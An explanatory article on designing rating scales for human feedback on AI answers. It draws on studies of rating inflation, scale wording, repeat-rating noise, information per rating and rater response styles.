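Suppose that half of all workers do good work 80% of the time and the other half do so 20% of the time. Good work is worth 1 and bad work 0, and employers pay each worker what they expect the work to be worth. If every employer scores honestly, a worker earns 0.68 after a good score and 0.32 after a bad one, so a bad score costs the worker 0.36. An employer who feels half of that loss, or 0.18, and values honesty at 0.10 will give a good score even for bad work.

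If every employer hides bad work, a good score carries no information and earns the worker only 0.50. A bad score then lowers the worker's earnings by 0.18, half as much as before. In this two-score model, the pressure to inflate weakens as inflation spreads, and ratings settle at a stable level. On a five-star scale, inflation can happen more gradually. When most workers have a 5, a 4 begins to look bad to future employers, so employers who want to avoid hurting a worker's prospects stop giving 4s.

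A change on the platform let the researchers test this explanation. In March 2015 the company announced that it would show each worker's average private score on the worker's profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that workers could not tell who had given each one. Private scores began rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. The gap between the actual score and the score predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points, a small but clear effect.

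Fear of retaliation is an unlikely cause because the employers stayed nearly anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers do not want to harm a worker, but they acknowledge that workers may also have started asking for higher private scores. The platform made the change for everyone at once, so the researchers had no control group.

The model predicts much less inflation when raters don't feel any of the loss a low rating causes. Few people feel guilty about giving a blender two stars, for example. Consistent with this, product and film ratings are lower and more spread out than ratings of people.

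### A trial of six wordings

Garg and Johari (2019), in *Designing Informative Rating Systems*, tested whether better wording could keep ratings from clustering at the top of the scale. For 90 days in the summer of 2018, the same labor market added one private question to its feedback form. It randomly assigned each employer to one of six versions of the question or to a control group without it. Each version received about 27,000 ratings, which the researchers coded from 0 (worst) to 5 (best).

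| Version | Answer choices | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4.59 |
| Adjectives | Terrible, Mediocre, Good, Great, Phenomenal, Best possible freelancer! | 3.65 |
| Average | Six steps from "Worst Freelancer I've Hired" to "Best Freelancer I've Hired" | 3.76 |
| Average, with a note that the answer will not affect the worker's score | Same | 3.78 |
| Average, in random order | Same | 3.46 |
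| Expectation | Six steps from "Much worse than I expected" to "Beyond what I could have expected" | 3.34 |

On the numeric scale, 80.6% of ratings were a 5, while at most 35.8% of ratings on any verbal scale were at the top. The Numeric and Adjectives versions asked the same question, so the difference in their ratings comes from the answer choices alone.

The verbal scales had two negative levels, one neutral level and three positive ones, so an employer could praise a worker without using the top level. Garg and Johari suggest that people dislike feeling dishonest. An employer can comfortably give a mediocre worker five stars because five stars has come to mean "fine", but she would feel she was lying if she called the same worker the best she had ever hired.

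Telling employers that their answer would not affect the worker's score changed the mean by only 0.02. Either they had already guessed that the question was a test, or worry about the worker had little influence on their answers. The wording of the levels made far more difference than the reassurance.

Random answers would also produce a wide spread, so Garg and Johari checked whether the ratings predicted rehiring. Workers with the top rating on the Average scale were 1.56 times as likely as workers overall to get another job from the same employer during the trial, compared with 1.18 times for workers with a 5 on the numeric scale. Part of this gap arises because the top Average rating was more selective: a third of workers reached it, while four-fifths got a 5. But the numeric scale lacked that selectivity, so it could not single out the best of that four-fifths.

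The researchers also estimated each worker's quality from the ratings that other employers gave under the other versions of the question. Numeric ratings barely separated medium-quality workers from high-quality ones, while ratings on the Average scale separated them better. The quality estimates are noisy because many rest on only about three ratings.

The verbal ratings did not rise noticeably during the 90 days, whereas ratings on a numeric scale that the platform launched in 2007 rose from about 3.8 to 4.1 in three months. But three months is a short time, and in 2018 the answers had no consequences for the workers.

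On the Average and Expectation scales, individual employers became more generous as they rated more workers. Each earlier rating raised an employer's next one by about 0.01 points, which would add up to roughly a full point after 100 ratings. Ratings on the Adjectives scale showed no such rise. Few employers rate 100 workers in three months, but a paid annotator may rate 100 answers in a few days.

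### Choosing among candidate scales

Garg and Johari also developed a method for choosing a scale by experiment:

1. Collect ratings on each candidate scale for workers whose quality is already roughly known.
2. For each scale, calculate how often workers of low, medium and high quality receive each answer.
3. Assign a number to each answer and calculate how fast the average scores would put the workers in the right order as ratings accumulate.

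The third step gives a learning rate r. After k rounds of ratings, the ranking errors shrink roughly in proportion to exp(−r × k). A scale with twice the learning rate therefore needs about half as many ratings to reach the same accuracy.

When ratings crowd at the top of the scale, a developer needs more of them to tell two models apart. Suppose one language model's answers get the top score 85% of the time and another's 80%. The developer needs about 460 ratings of each model before the difference is twice its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If a more demanding top label lowers the shares to 45% and 20%, about 26 ratings of each are enough.

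In the labor market data, every verbal scale had a higher learning rate than the numeric one. The researchers also searched for the best number to assign to each answer. On the numeric scale, for instance, the second-highest answer worked best when counted as 3.45 instead of 4. These adjustments helped less than changing the words did.

Garg and Johari repeated the exercise on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, with items that experts had already rated. This setting is closer to paid annotation. They found that similar-looking scales can perform very differently, and that only an experiment can show which is better. Designers of AI feedback scales should therefore test several sets of labels before paying to collect a large number of ratings.

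### What carries over to AI feedback

Nobody loses pay when an annotator gives a chatbot's answer a low score. In the model of Filippas and colleagues, raters who cause no such loss and value honesty even slightly will rate honestly. The main cause of rating inflation in marketplaces is therefore weak when annotators rate chatbots. It may be stronger when they rate example answers written by other contractors, because a low score could mean less work for a colleague.

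Politeness may also inflate ratings. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported in 1999 that people rated a computer they had worked with more favorably when that computer asked for the evaluation than when they answered on a different computer or on paper. Users are in much the same position when a chatbot ends a conversation by asking whether it was helpful. Annotators usually enter their scores on a separate page, so politeness should affect them less.

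A more serious problem is that models improve while the top of the scale stays fixed. Suppose an old model's answers deserve a 3, a 4 and a 5 in equal numbers, its successor's deserve a 5, a 6 and a 7, and the next model's deserve a 6, a 7 and an 8. On a five-point scale, the three models average 4, 5 and 5. This *ceiling effect* differs from inflation because the answers have improved and raters' standards haven't slipped. It still harms training, because a reward model trained on these ratings has the same target for a good answer and an excellent one, so the language model earns no extra reward for writing the excellent one. Filippas and colleagues warn that once scores pile up at the highest level, statistical corrections cannot recover the lost information.

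Demanding criteria leave more room at the top of a scale than general praise does. For *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), four experts judged questions about research papers without knowing whether each question came from a human reviewer or a language model. They marked each question 0 or 1 on whether it took real thought to answer, whether it rested on evidence from the paper and whether it was anchored in the paper's content. The researchers chose a yes-or-no scale to reduce ambiguity and keep the experts consistent.

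The human questions met 1.57 of the three criteria on average. Questions from OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, met 0.80, and those from the older Qwen2.5-32B met 0.05. Even the human questions left almost half of the scale unused, so a better model would have had room to score higher. But a criterion can also be too demanding. Sharma and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on human questions, and its score from their reward model went from 0.02 to 0.03 out of 3. Scores this close to the bottom of the scale could not have revealed a modest improvement.

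Standards can also drift between batches of annotation. Annotators who have read fluent answers for months may come to expect fluency and give a 3 to an answer they would once have given a 4. New staff or revised guidelines can move scores in either direction. If scores drift upward, the model seems to improve even when it hasn't, and a downward drift can hide real improvement.

The wording of the top level affects which of these problems a developer faces. A scale topped by "The best answer I have seen" always has room for better answers, but the meaning of that level changes as models improve. "Correct, complete and needs no editing" keeps its meaning, though a strong model may earn it nearly every time. The Average and Expectation wordings from the labor market both depend on the rater's past experience, so they suit comparisons within a batch better than across years.

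### Why comparisons do not inflate

A forced comparison has one winner and one loser, so half of the answers win however generous the annotators feel. If the form allows ties, though, lenient annotators may call more pairs equal. In graded comparisons, annotators' sense of what counts as "much better" can also drift.

Comparisons can still run into a ceiling when a developer measures progress by the win rate against a fixed old model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the win rate depends on the new model's lead as follows:

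| Lead over the old model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |

A model's first point of lead adds 23 percentage points to its win rate, and the fifth adds about one. With 200 comparisons per model, a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. If annotators directly compare a model with a lead of 4 and one with a lead of 5, the better one should win 73% of the time.

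The developer can avoid this ceiling by replacing the old opponent before the win rate gets too high and having annotators compare the old opponent with the new one. The leads then add up, so if a model leads the new opponent by 2 and the new opponent leads the old one by 3, the model leads the old one by 5. Saturation is mainly a problem in evaluation, because training pairs often come from the same model and are closer in quality.

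### Labels, reference items and the share of top scores

A developer who uses ratings should describe every level in words, include more levels for good answers than for bad ones, and reserve the top level for answers of a quality that is rare at the time. If annotators work in several languages, the developer should test each translation separately, because people in different cultures may interpret the same scale differently.

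Some rating scales don't need to separate good from very good. Garg and Johari note that the ride company Lyft describes four stars out of five as "OK, could have been better". That wording suits a company that mainly wants to find bad drivers. Likewise, a developer who only wants to screen out harmful answers can accept a scale on which most answers get full marks.

To detect drift, the developer can include the same *reference items*, answers with agreed scores that every rater judges, in every batch. The reference items have the same use as the written comments in the labor market study, as a second measure that reveals a change in standards:

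real improvement = change in the mean for new answers − change in the mean for reference items

Suppose a model's answers average 3.6 in the spring and its successor's average 3.9 in the fall. If the average for the reference items also rose, from 3.2 to 3.5, the annotators became more lenient and the new model is no better than the old one. Subtracting this drift from the new model's score assumes that it affects all answers equally, so the reference items should cover the whole scale and look like ordinary work. If annotators start to recognize them, the developer can replace a few at a time and use the rest to compare batches.

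The developer should also track the share of top scores, separately for reference items and new answers:

| Reference items | New answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Rising | The answers are better and may soon reach the ceiling |
| Rising | Rising | Standards have slipped, perhaps alongside real improvement |
| Falling | Steady | Stricter standards are hiding an improvement |

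If standards have slipped, the annotators need to review the labels and the agreed scores together. If the answers are approaching the top of the scale, the developer can use harder prompts, add a more demanding top level or ask for comparisons instead. Filippas and colleagues expect a higher top level to help only temporarily in marketplaces, and as AI models steadily improve, their answers will come to cluster at the new top level too. Whenever the scale changes, annotators should use the old and new versions side by side for a while, as Garg and Johari suggest for online platforms, so that the developer can relate the new scores to the old.

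## Choosing how fine the scale is: repeat ratings and noise

A developer must also decide how many levels a scale should have. A finer scale lets raters record smaller differences between answers, but the extra detail is useful only if they would record the same differences again. Researchers test this by asking people to judge the same material twice. *Repeat consistency* is how often a person's two judgments match, or how close they are.

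### How well people repeat their ratings

Film viewers often change their ratings. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems* (Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues, 2011), a patent application by the telephone company Telefónica, builds on an earlier study in which the same researchers asked people to rate films more than once. The root mean square difference (the square root of the average squared difference) between a person's two ratings of a film ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars. If people only ever changed a rating by one star, the lower figure would mean that they changed 31% of their ratings, and the higher figure 67%.

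Kevin Jasberg and Sergej Sizov ran a stricter test with film and television trailers in *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017). They recruited 67 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland on a crowdsourcing platform and had them rate five trailers five times each on a five-star scale, with other trailers in between to blur their memory of earlier ratings. They found that only 35% of users gave constant ratings, about half used two different ratings and 15% used three or more.

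The 35% probably refers to combinations of a person and a trailer, since ratings varied in 213 of the 335 combinations and stayed constant in 36%. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *Assessment of Prediction Techniques*, report less consistency in an experiment of the same design, with 27% constant and 49% showing three or more different ratings. In both cases people repeated their ratings within a single survey, so changing tastes are unlikely to explain why their ratings of the same trailer differed.

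### The magic barrier

Noise in people's ratings limits how well any program can predict them. Researchers on recommender systems call the limit the *magic barrier*. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it from a simple model in which each rating is the sum of a person's expected rating of an item and random noise:

rating = expected rating + noise

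The best possible program predicts the expected rating every time. It still misses each actual rating by the noise, so its root mean square error is

magic barrier = √(average variance of the noise)

where the average runs over all combinations of a person and an item. Any other program also makes errors of its own, and the squares add up:

total error² = magic barrier² + own error²

Suppose the barrier is 0.60 stars. A program whose own error is 0.30 stars has a measured error of 0.67, and one whose own error is 0.15 has a measured error of 0.62. Halving the program's own error lowers its measured error by only 8%.

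Noise in the ratings can even reverse a ranking of prediction rules. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (Jasberg and Sizov, 2017) compares three simple rules on the trailer ratings: always predicting three stars, repeating the person's first rating, and predicting the average of the person's ratings. Their order changed depending on which round of ratings served as the test, and the rule that repeats the first rating could come out best or worst.

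Estimating the barrier requires at least two ratings of the same item by the same person. In 2011 the German film site Moviepilot asked users to re-rate films they had already rated. The study collected 6,299 second ratings from 306 users. Said and Bellogín average the two ratings and measure how far each lies from that average. If a user rates a film 3 and then 4, the average is 3.5 and the estimated noise is 0.5.

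That estimate is too low, because the average of two ratings moves with their noise. If two ratings differ by d, the unbiased estimate of the noise variance is d²/2. Over many pairs of ratings, with d now standing for the root mean square difference, this gives

noise per rating = d / √2

When two ratings of an item differ by one star, the noise is 0.71 stars rather than 0.5. Said and Bellogín's procedure therefore underestimates the barrier by about 30% when there are two ratings per item. The corrected formula gives a noise of 0.39 to 0.58 stars per rating for the differences that Amatriain and colleagues measured.

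Jasberg and Sizov estimated the barrier for the trailers at about 0.733 stars. They left out the combinations in which the rating never changed, which raises the figure, and divided the squared deviations by five instead of four, which lowers it. Correcting both choices gives a noise of about 0.65 stars.

They then applied the noise measured in the trailer ratings to the Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009. They estimated a barrier of 0.669 stars, compared with the winning entry's error of 0.8567, and concluded that predictions could still improve by about 20%. This assumes that Netflix customers rated films as inconsistently as crowd workers rated trailers. If the customers were less consistent than that, the winning entry was closer to the barrier.

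The same limit applies when a developer tests a reward model on single human ratings. It limits the measured error, but the model can still learn people's expected ratings more accurately than any single rating shows them, because noise in the training data partly averages out. To see the improvement, the developer can collect several ratings of each test answer, since averaging four independent ratings halves the noise.

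### Information and time

Ratings on a two-point scale are easy to repeat because the scale makes few distinctions. Someone who likes a film may give it four stars one time and five the next, but a thumbs-up every time. A fair test of scales therefore has to count the extra distinctions a finer scale records as well as its noise.

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, do this with *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For two ratings R₁ and R₂ of the same item by the same person,

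information = Σ P(R₁, R₂) × log₂( P(R₁, R₂) / (P(R₁) × P(R₂)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of scores. Nobody can observe a preference directly, but if the two ratings depend on the same preference and are otherwise independent, the information they share is at most the information that one rating contains about the preference. The formula then gives a safe minimum. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, the estimate can be too high.

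Kluver and colleagues applied the measure to an older experiment in which MovieLens users rated films again on three different scales:

| Scale | Bits per rating |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.423 |
| 6 points | 0.825 |
| 10 points | 0.813 |

A six-point scale yielded nearly twice as much information as a two-point scale, but a ten-point scale yielded no more than the six-point one. The ten-point ratings carried less than one bit, out of a theoretical maximum of 3.3. In the study's simulations, information also rose with the number of choices and then leveled off.

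Finer scales take longer to use. Sparling and Sen, in *Rating*, timed 348 people as they rated films and product reviews in an online survey in February 2010. For the reviews, participants read the text and judged how helpful it was, which resembles judging a chatbot's answer. The table gives the average seconds per item.

| | "Like" button | Thumbs up or down | Five stars | 100-point slider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
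| Films | 3.12 | 3.91 | 4.09 | 5.13 |
| Product reviews | 13.59 | 15.47 | 16.39 | 17.06 |

The difference between thumbs and stars was too small to rule out chance. Sparling and Sen also measured mental effort by timing how quickly participants clicked a button when it turned red. Participants reacted faster when rating with the "like" button, but times did not clearly differ among the other three scales.

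Kluver and colleagues estimated that a two-point scale collects 0.108 bits of information per second and a ten-point scale 0.188. The finer scale's advantage should be at least as large for AI feedback, because annotators spend most of their time reading. If reading two long answers takes three minutes, taking a second longer to click a rating barely changes the total time.

### When a coarse scale is the better choice

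The calculation changes when people rate voluntarily, because a simpler scale can bring in more ratings. In a 2016 test, Netflix collected three times as many ratings with thumbs as with stars, and it replaced the stars the following year. By Kluver and colleagues' figures, three thumbs ratings carry up to 1.27 bits, compared with about 0.82 for one rating on the six-point scale. Netflix may therefore have gained information by switching, even though each thumbs rating carries less, if the additional ratings were as careful as the others.

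Sparling and Sen found a much smaller effect. Their participants rated 73.9% of the items with thumbs, 69.5% with stars and 67.9% with the slider. People who agree to take a survey have already decided to give ratings, whereas most people watching a film have not. Paid annotators are more like the survey participants, so a coarse scale saves them a little time but does not triple the number of judgments.

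A coarse scale can also suppress small biases. Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and colleagues reported in 2025 on a gig-work platform that replaced five-star ratings with thumbs up or down. Under the star system, customers rated nonwhite workers slightly lower than white workers. The gap disappeared after the change. A customer with a mild prejudice can give four stars instead of five, but giving satisfactory work a thumbs down is a much bigger step.

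An annotator who slightly dislikes a dialect or writing style could take one point off a good answer on a five-point scale but still give it a thumbs-up. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating would hide this bias, but it would also hide real differences in quality of the same size. A forced comparison remains exposed to the bias, because even a slight one is enough to decide between two equally good answers.

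The value of a finer scale also depends on what the developer does with the ratings. Kagrecha and colleagues studied how well answers from a small group predict the distribution of answers in a whole population. Their baseline method shifted the group's answers toward a prior expectation. More sophisticated methods also learned how answers to different questions correlate. These methods barely improved on the baseline with yes-or-no answers, but with five-point answers they matched its accuracy with about half as many people.

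Those results come from questions about social attitudes, and the patterns may be weaker for judgments of chatbot answers. Still, a developer who collects five-point ratings and then reduces them to "good" and "bad" discards detail that the raters provided.

### Why scores do not convert neatly

A developer who changes the number of points partway through a project has to convert the old scores. The obvious method is proportional:

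converted score = (position on the scale − 1) / (number of points − 1)

This turns 3 out of 5 into 0.5 on a range from 0 to 1. *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems* (Cena, Gena and colleagues, 2017) tested the method on 1,199 films that appear on five websites with different scales. After conversion, the same films averaged 0.69 on IMDb, which has ten stars, and 0.57 on FilmCrave, which has four stars with half-star steps. Yet films rated higher on one site were usually rated higher on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

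Cena and colleagues therefore recommend estimating a conversion from items with scores on both scales. For these two sites it is

FilmCrave score = 1.143 × IMDb score − 0.222

so a film with 0.80 on IMDb would get about 0.69 on FilmCrave. The websites have different users, so the gap may come from the people as much as from the scales. An earlier experiment by Cena's group removed this problem by asking the same people to rate the same item on several scales, and 40% of the ratings departed considerably from proportion.

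This problem especially matters when a developer merges public datasets. A 4 out of 5 from one project and a 75 out of 100 from another both convert to 0.75, but they may not reflect the same opinion. Comparisons are easier to merge if raters in every dataset only chose the better answer, but graded comparisons with different numbers of steps have the same problem.

### Repeated ratings and repeated comparisons

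When people repeat their judgments, a rating can shift by a fraction of a star, but a comparison can only stay the same or flip. To measure the consistency of both in the same way, a researcher can have people rate two items twice, derive an order from each round, and check how often the two orders match.

If the noise per rating is d/√2, the difference between two independent ratings has a noise of √2 times that, which is simply d. For items whose expected ratings are g stars apart, the chance p that one round puts them in the right order is

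p = Φ(g / d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both rounds agree when both are right or both are wrong:

repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)²

For two items half a star apart and d = 0.557, p is 82% and the repeat rate is 70%. With d = 0.8156, p is 73% and the repeat rate is 61%. The result depends heavily on the gap between the items:

| Gap between the items | Repeat rate, d = 0.557 | Repeat rate, d = 0.8156 |
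|---|---|---|
| 0.25 stars | 56% | 53% |
| 0.5 stars | 70% | 61% |
| 1 star | 93% | 80% |
| 2 stars | almost 100% | 99% |

In a study published in 2026, ten people repeated 75 comparisons and made the same choice 68.0% of the time. That rate is within the range for films half a star apart, so it doesn't suggest that comparisons are much more consistent than ratings.

But the two results are only roughly comparable. The half-star gap is arbitrary, and nobody knows how many stars apart the items in the 75 comparisons were. With so few comparisons, the true repeat rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The calculation also ignores rounding. On a scale of whole stars, people would give two films half a star apart the same score four or five times out of ten, while a forced comparison always produces an order.

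The calculation may also make ratings look worse than they are, because it treats the noise in the two ratings as independent. If someone in a bad mood rates both films low, the effect of the mood cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other, just as a constant offset does.

*Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, a 2011 paper by Nicolas Jones, Armelle Brun and Anne Boyer, tested the question more directly and found that comparisons were more stable than ratings. Early users of comparisons in AI training assumed the same. However, measures of stability easily favor the format with fewer possible answers. Someone who answers at random repeats a choice between two options 50% of the time, but a rating on a five-point scale only 20% of the time. A convincing test has to use the same people and items for both formats and compare the resulting rankings.

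A repeat rate of 68% can come from very different annotators. If every pair is equally hard, annotators pick their preferred answer with probability 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The same rate results if they have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68.

The repeat rate also limits how accurately a reward model can predict comparisons. A model that got every preference right would predict 80% of the choices in the first case and only 68% in the second. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs, the best possible accuracy lies between these two, as long as people choose independently each time. A reward model that scores 75% on such data might therefore be close to the limit, or it might still have room to improve.

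### Whether repeated answers are preferences

The coin-tossing annotator is the subject of a critique that appeared in April 2026. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked on combining human judgments without first checking whether the judgments express preferences. They divide annotators' responses into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to click something. The political scientist Philip Converse described the phenomenon in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again.
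- A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. It contains some information but may change with the context.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from the question or the form. Annotators may take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on, and then disagree without holding different values.
- A *genuine preference* stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and it predicts what the person actually chooses.

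Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgments, particularly between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, rest on stable preferences. They are concerned about contested questions, such as whether an answer about politics is neutral or whether a response is harmful. They also accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can reflect a real but weak preference and be a defensible basis for training. The repeat rate alone cannot distinguish such a preference from a mixture of firm opinions and guesses.

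An analysis of PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm judgments, showed that the problem affects real data. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Random answers could produce a shift of this size. Suppose 70% of annotators give a harmless prompt a 10, while the other 30% click anywhere on the scale and average 50. The overall mean is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22, which is 12 points too high. Adding more annotators with the same mix would not correct the error. Random choices in a comparison have a milder effect, because they pull the result toward an even split without reversing the majority.

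The result does not prove that the remaining annotators were right. Removing people also removes their views, and inconsistent annotators may differ from consistent ones in age, language or opinion. A majority close to 50% can flip after a small change in the panel. Because the effect is large, the choice of whom to exclude matters, and a developer should report results with and without the excluded annotators.

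*Position* recommends different remedies for different kinds of response. Developers should exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. They should interpret constructed preferences cautiously and improve how they ask. For artifacts, they should fix the form or screen the annotators. They can train on genuine preferences and, where people disagree, use methods that represent more than one view.

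To tell the four apart, Ghafouri and colleagues want datasets to include items repeated in different sessions, equivalent questions in different words, a random order of presentation and several questions about each concept. Repetition alone is not enough, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can give consistent ratings while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask.

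### How many points to use

A rough calculation shows why very fine scales add little. Rounding to steps of size h adds a variance of about h²/12 to the noise. If a rater's opinion of an answer varies with a noise of half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, rounding to whole points brings the total noise to about the higher of the levels that Amatriain and colleagues measured.

| Scale from 1 to 5 | Number of levels | Total noise | Ratings needed, relative to a scale without steps |
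|---|---|---|---|
| Whole points | 5 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Half points | 9 | 0.52 | 1.08 |
| Quarter points | 17 | 0.51 | 1.02 |

Going from five levels to nine reduces the number of ratings needed by about a fifth, but doubling the number of levels again reduces it by only another 6%. A convenient rule is to make the steps about as large as the noise, which requires only 8% more ratings than a scale without steps. Steps much larger than the noise are worse than the formula suggests. If everyone agrees that an answer deserves a 3.4 and the scale offers only whole numbers, they will all give it a 3, and collecting more ratings will not recover the difference.

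The calculation assumes that raters use every level and are no noisier on the finer scale, but either assumption may be wrong. MovieLens users chose half-star ratings less often than whole stars, so its ten-step scale worked partly like a five-step one. Similarly, if nearly all answers get a 4 or a 5, a five-point scale is in practice a two-point scale.

Survey research supports a similar range. According to Cena and colleagues' review, Preston and Colman found in 2000 that scales with two to four points were the least reliable and the worst at distinguishing between items, while participants preferred scales with seven, nine or ten. Other survey researchers concluded that the best number of points depends on the question.

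For paid annotators, five to seven levels, each with a verbal description, are a sensible start, and nine or ten are worth testing if the annotators prove consistent. A 100-point slider mostly adds time, because it is hard to write 100 descriptions that anyone can tell apart. Thumbs up or down suits volunteers, for whom a quick click matters more, and questions with only two answers, such as whether a response leaks private information.

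### How to run a repeat check

The noise depends on the task, so a developer should measure it in a pilot instead of borrowing a figure from films. A repeat check requires few changes to an ordinary collection:

1. Choose the items to repeat at random. Amatriain and colleagues found that correcting extreme ratings improved predictions the most, but extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, so a check based on them alone would misstate the noise.
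2. Show the items again in a later session, mixed with new ones and without the earlier answer. A gap of several days makes memory less likely to help. A gap of months may measure a real change of standards as well as noise.
3. Keep the wording, the scale and the order of the answers unchanged. The developer can vary them in a separate test.
4. For ratings, calculate the difference d between the second score and the first. If the average of d is clearly above or below zero, standards have drifted, and the developer should subtract that average from each difference first. The noise is then √(average of d² / 2).
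5. For comparisons, calculate the share of choices that stayed the same, and count ties separately.

One hundred repeated ratings are enough to estimate the noise to within about 14%. If the true repeat rate for comparisons is 68%, 100 repeated comparisons would give a result between about 59% and 77%, and 400 would narrow that to between 63% and 73%. In a collection of 2,000 judgments, 100 repeats add 5% to the cost.

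Estimates for individual annotators need more caution. If annotators typically repeat 68% of their choices and the developer checks only ten, nearly one in five of these typical annotators will repeat five or fewer and seem to be guessing. Before dismissing anyone, the developer should add repeats and look at which choices changed. Annotators normally reverse some choices between nearly equal answers, but reversing a choice between a correct answer and a plainly wrong one suggests carelessness or an unclear instruction.

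To choose between two scales, the developer can randomly assign raters to them, have the raters judge the same items twice, and compare the information per rating and per second. Kluver and colleagues proposed this design but had not yet carried it out. The information formula needs a lot of data for fine scales, because a pair of ratings can combine in 100 ways on a ten-point scale but only four ways on a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale. With a few hundred repeats, chance patterns make the finer scale look more informative than it is. The developer can reduce this error by grouping neighboring scores, or choose the scale with Garg and Johari's method instead.

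## Correcting for raters who use the scale differently

Asking someone to rate the same item twice shows how much her judgments vary, but not whether her 70 means the same as someone else's. A strict rater who gives the same low score both times looks consistent. Survey researchers call this kind of strictness a *response style*, a lasting tendency to use a scale in a particular way whatever the question is about.

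### Agreeing, extreme and middling styles

People with an agreeing style tend to give high ratings and agree with statements, which raises the offset in the model of offset and stretch. People with an extreme style favor the ends of the scale, which increases the stretch, and people with a middling style favor the center, which reduces it.

Rating styles are hard to measure because someone who often gives top marks may really like what she sees. To avoid this problem, Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, had 2,965 students rate the same 30 imaginary people on five-point scales. When students didn't choose the midpoint, they chose one of the two ends 49% of the time in Hong Kong, 58% in the German sample, 67% in the American sample and 72% in Changchun, in northeastern China.

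Translation can't explain all of this, since students in Beijing and Hong Kong read the same Chinese text, and those in Beijing chose the ends of the scale 64% of the time. A person's country is also a poor guide to how that person uses the scale, since differences between the samples accounted for only 8.2% of the variance in extreme responding.

The students also rated their own conscientiousness, mostly above the midpoint, where an extreme response style pushes scores up. Mõttus and colleagues removed the part of these self-ratings that response style could predict. The ranking of individuals barely changed (a correlation of 0.98 with the original), but the ranking of the 22 samples changed considerably (0.68), and Hong Kong climbed 11 places. Style explains little of the difference between two individuals, but it affects group comparisons more because averaging over a hundred people cancels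 most individual differences and leaves the style they share. A developer who compares average ratings from annotators in two countries faces the same problem.

If students in some places are both more conscientious and more emphatic, this correction also removed a real difference in conscientiousness.

Other surveys confirm that response styles vary between countries. Anne-Wil Harzing found clear clusters of countries in a 26-country study that she summarizes in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017). Age, education and similar traits predict response style less well. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, cites a Belgian study in which these traits explained between 1.4% and 8.3% of the variance, depending on the style.

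The review also describes how the survey itself affects responses. People agree more and choose the ends of the scale more often on the telephone than on paper or online. When answering in a second language, they agree less, choose the ends less often, and use the midpoint more. This matters for annotators who judge English answers but grew up with another language. One experiment found that labeling every level in words reduced extreme responding but increased agreement, so ratings from labeled scales still need correction.

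Response styles can also make separate qualities seem related. Baumgartner and Steenkamp, in *Response styles in marketing research*, studied consumers in 11 European Union countries. After they controlled for style, the correlation of caring about health with caring about quality fell from 0.40 to 0.20, and its correlation with ethnocentrism fell from 0.28 to 0.02. If annotators score an answer for correctness, clarity and helpfulness, part of the correlation among the three scores may come from how the annotators use the scale.

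### Centering and z-scores

The simplest correction is *centering*, which subtracts each rater's average from all of that rater's scores. A *z-score* also divides the result by the rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose Clara and David rate the same three answers from 0 to 100:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's scores | 80 | 70 | 60 |
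| David's scores | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Clara, centered | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| David, centered | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Clara, z-scores | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| David, z-scores | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Centering removes the offset between Clara's and David's ratings, and z-scoring also removes the difference in spread. Both work here because Clara and David rated the same answers. If Clara's three answers had been better than David's, centering would have removed that difference in quality too.

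Z-scores need more ratings per person than centering does. If a rater gives only two different scores, the z-scores are always +0.71 and −0.71, whether the original scores were 90 and 10 or 71 and 70. They keep only which answer the rater preferred, which is the same information a comparison would have given.

Conference reviewers typically give only a few ratings each. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) quotes John Langford, program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried correcting reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

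### Separating the rater from the item

Recommender systems commonly start from a baseline that Yehuda Koren, a member of the team that won the Netflix Prize, popularized:

predicted score = overall mean + user offset + item offset

The program estimates all the offsets together. Suppose the overall mean is 60 and a rater averages 75. Centering treats her as 15 points too generous. But if other people's ratings indicate that the answers she received are 12 points better than average, the program attributes 12 of the 15 points to the answers and 3 to her.

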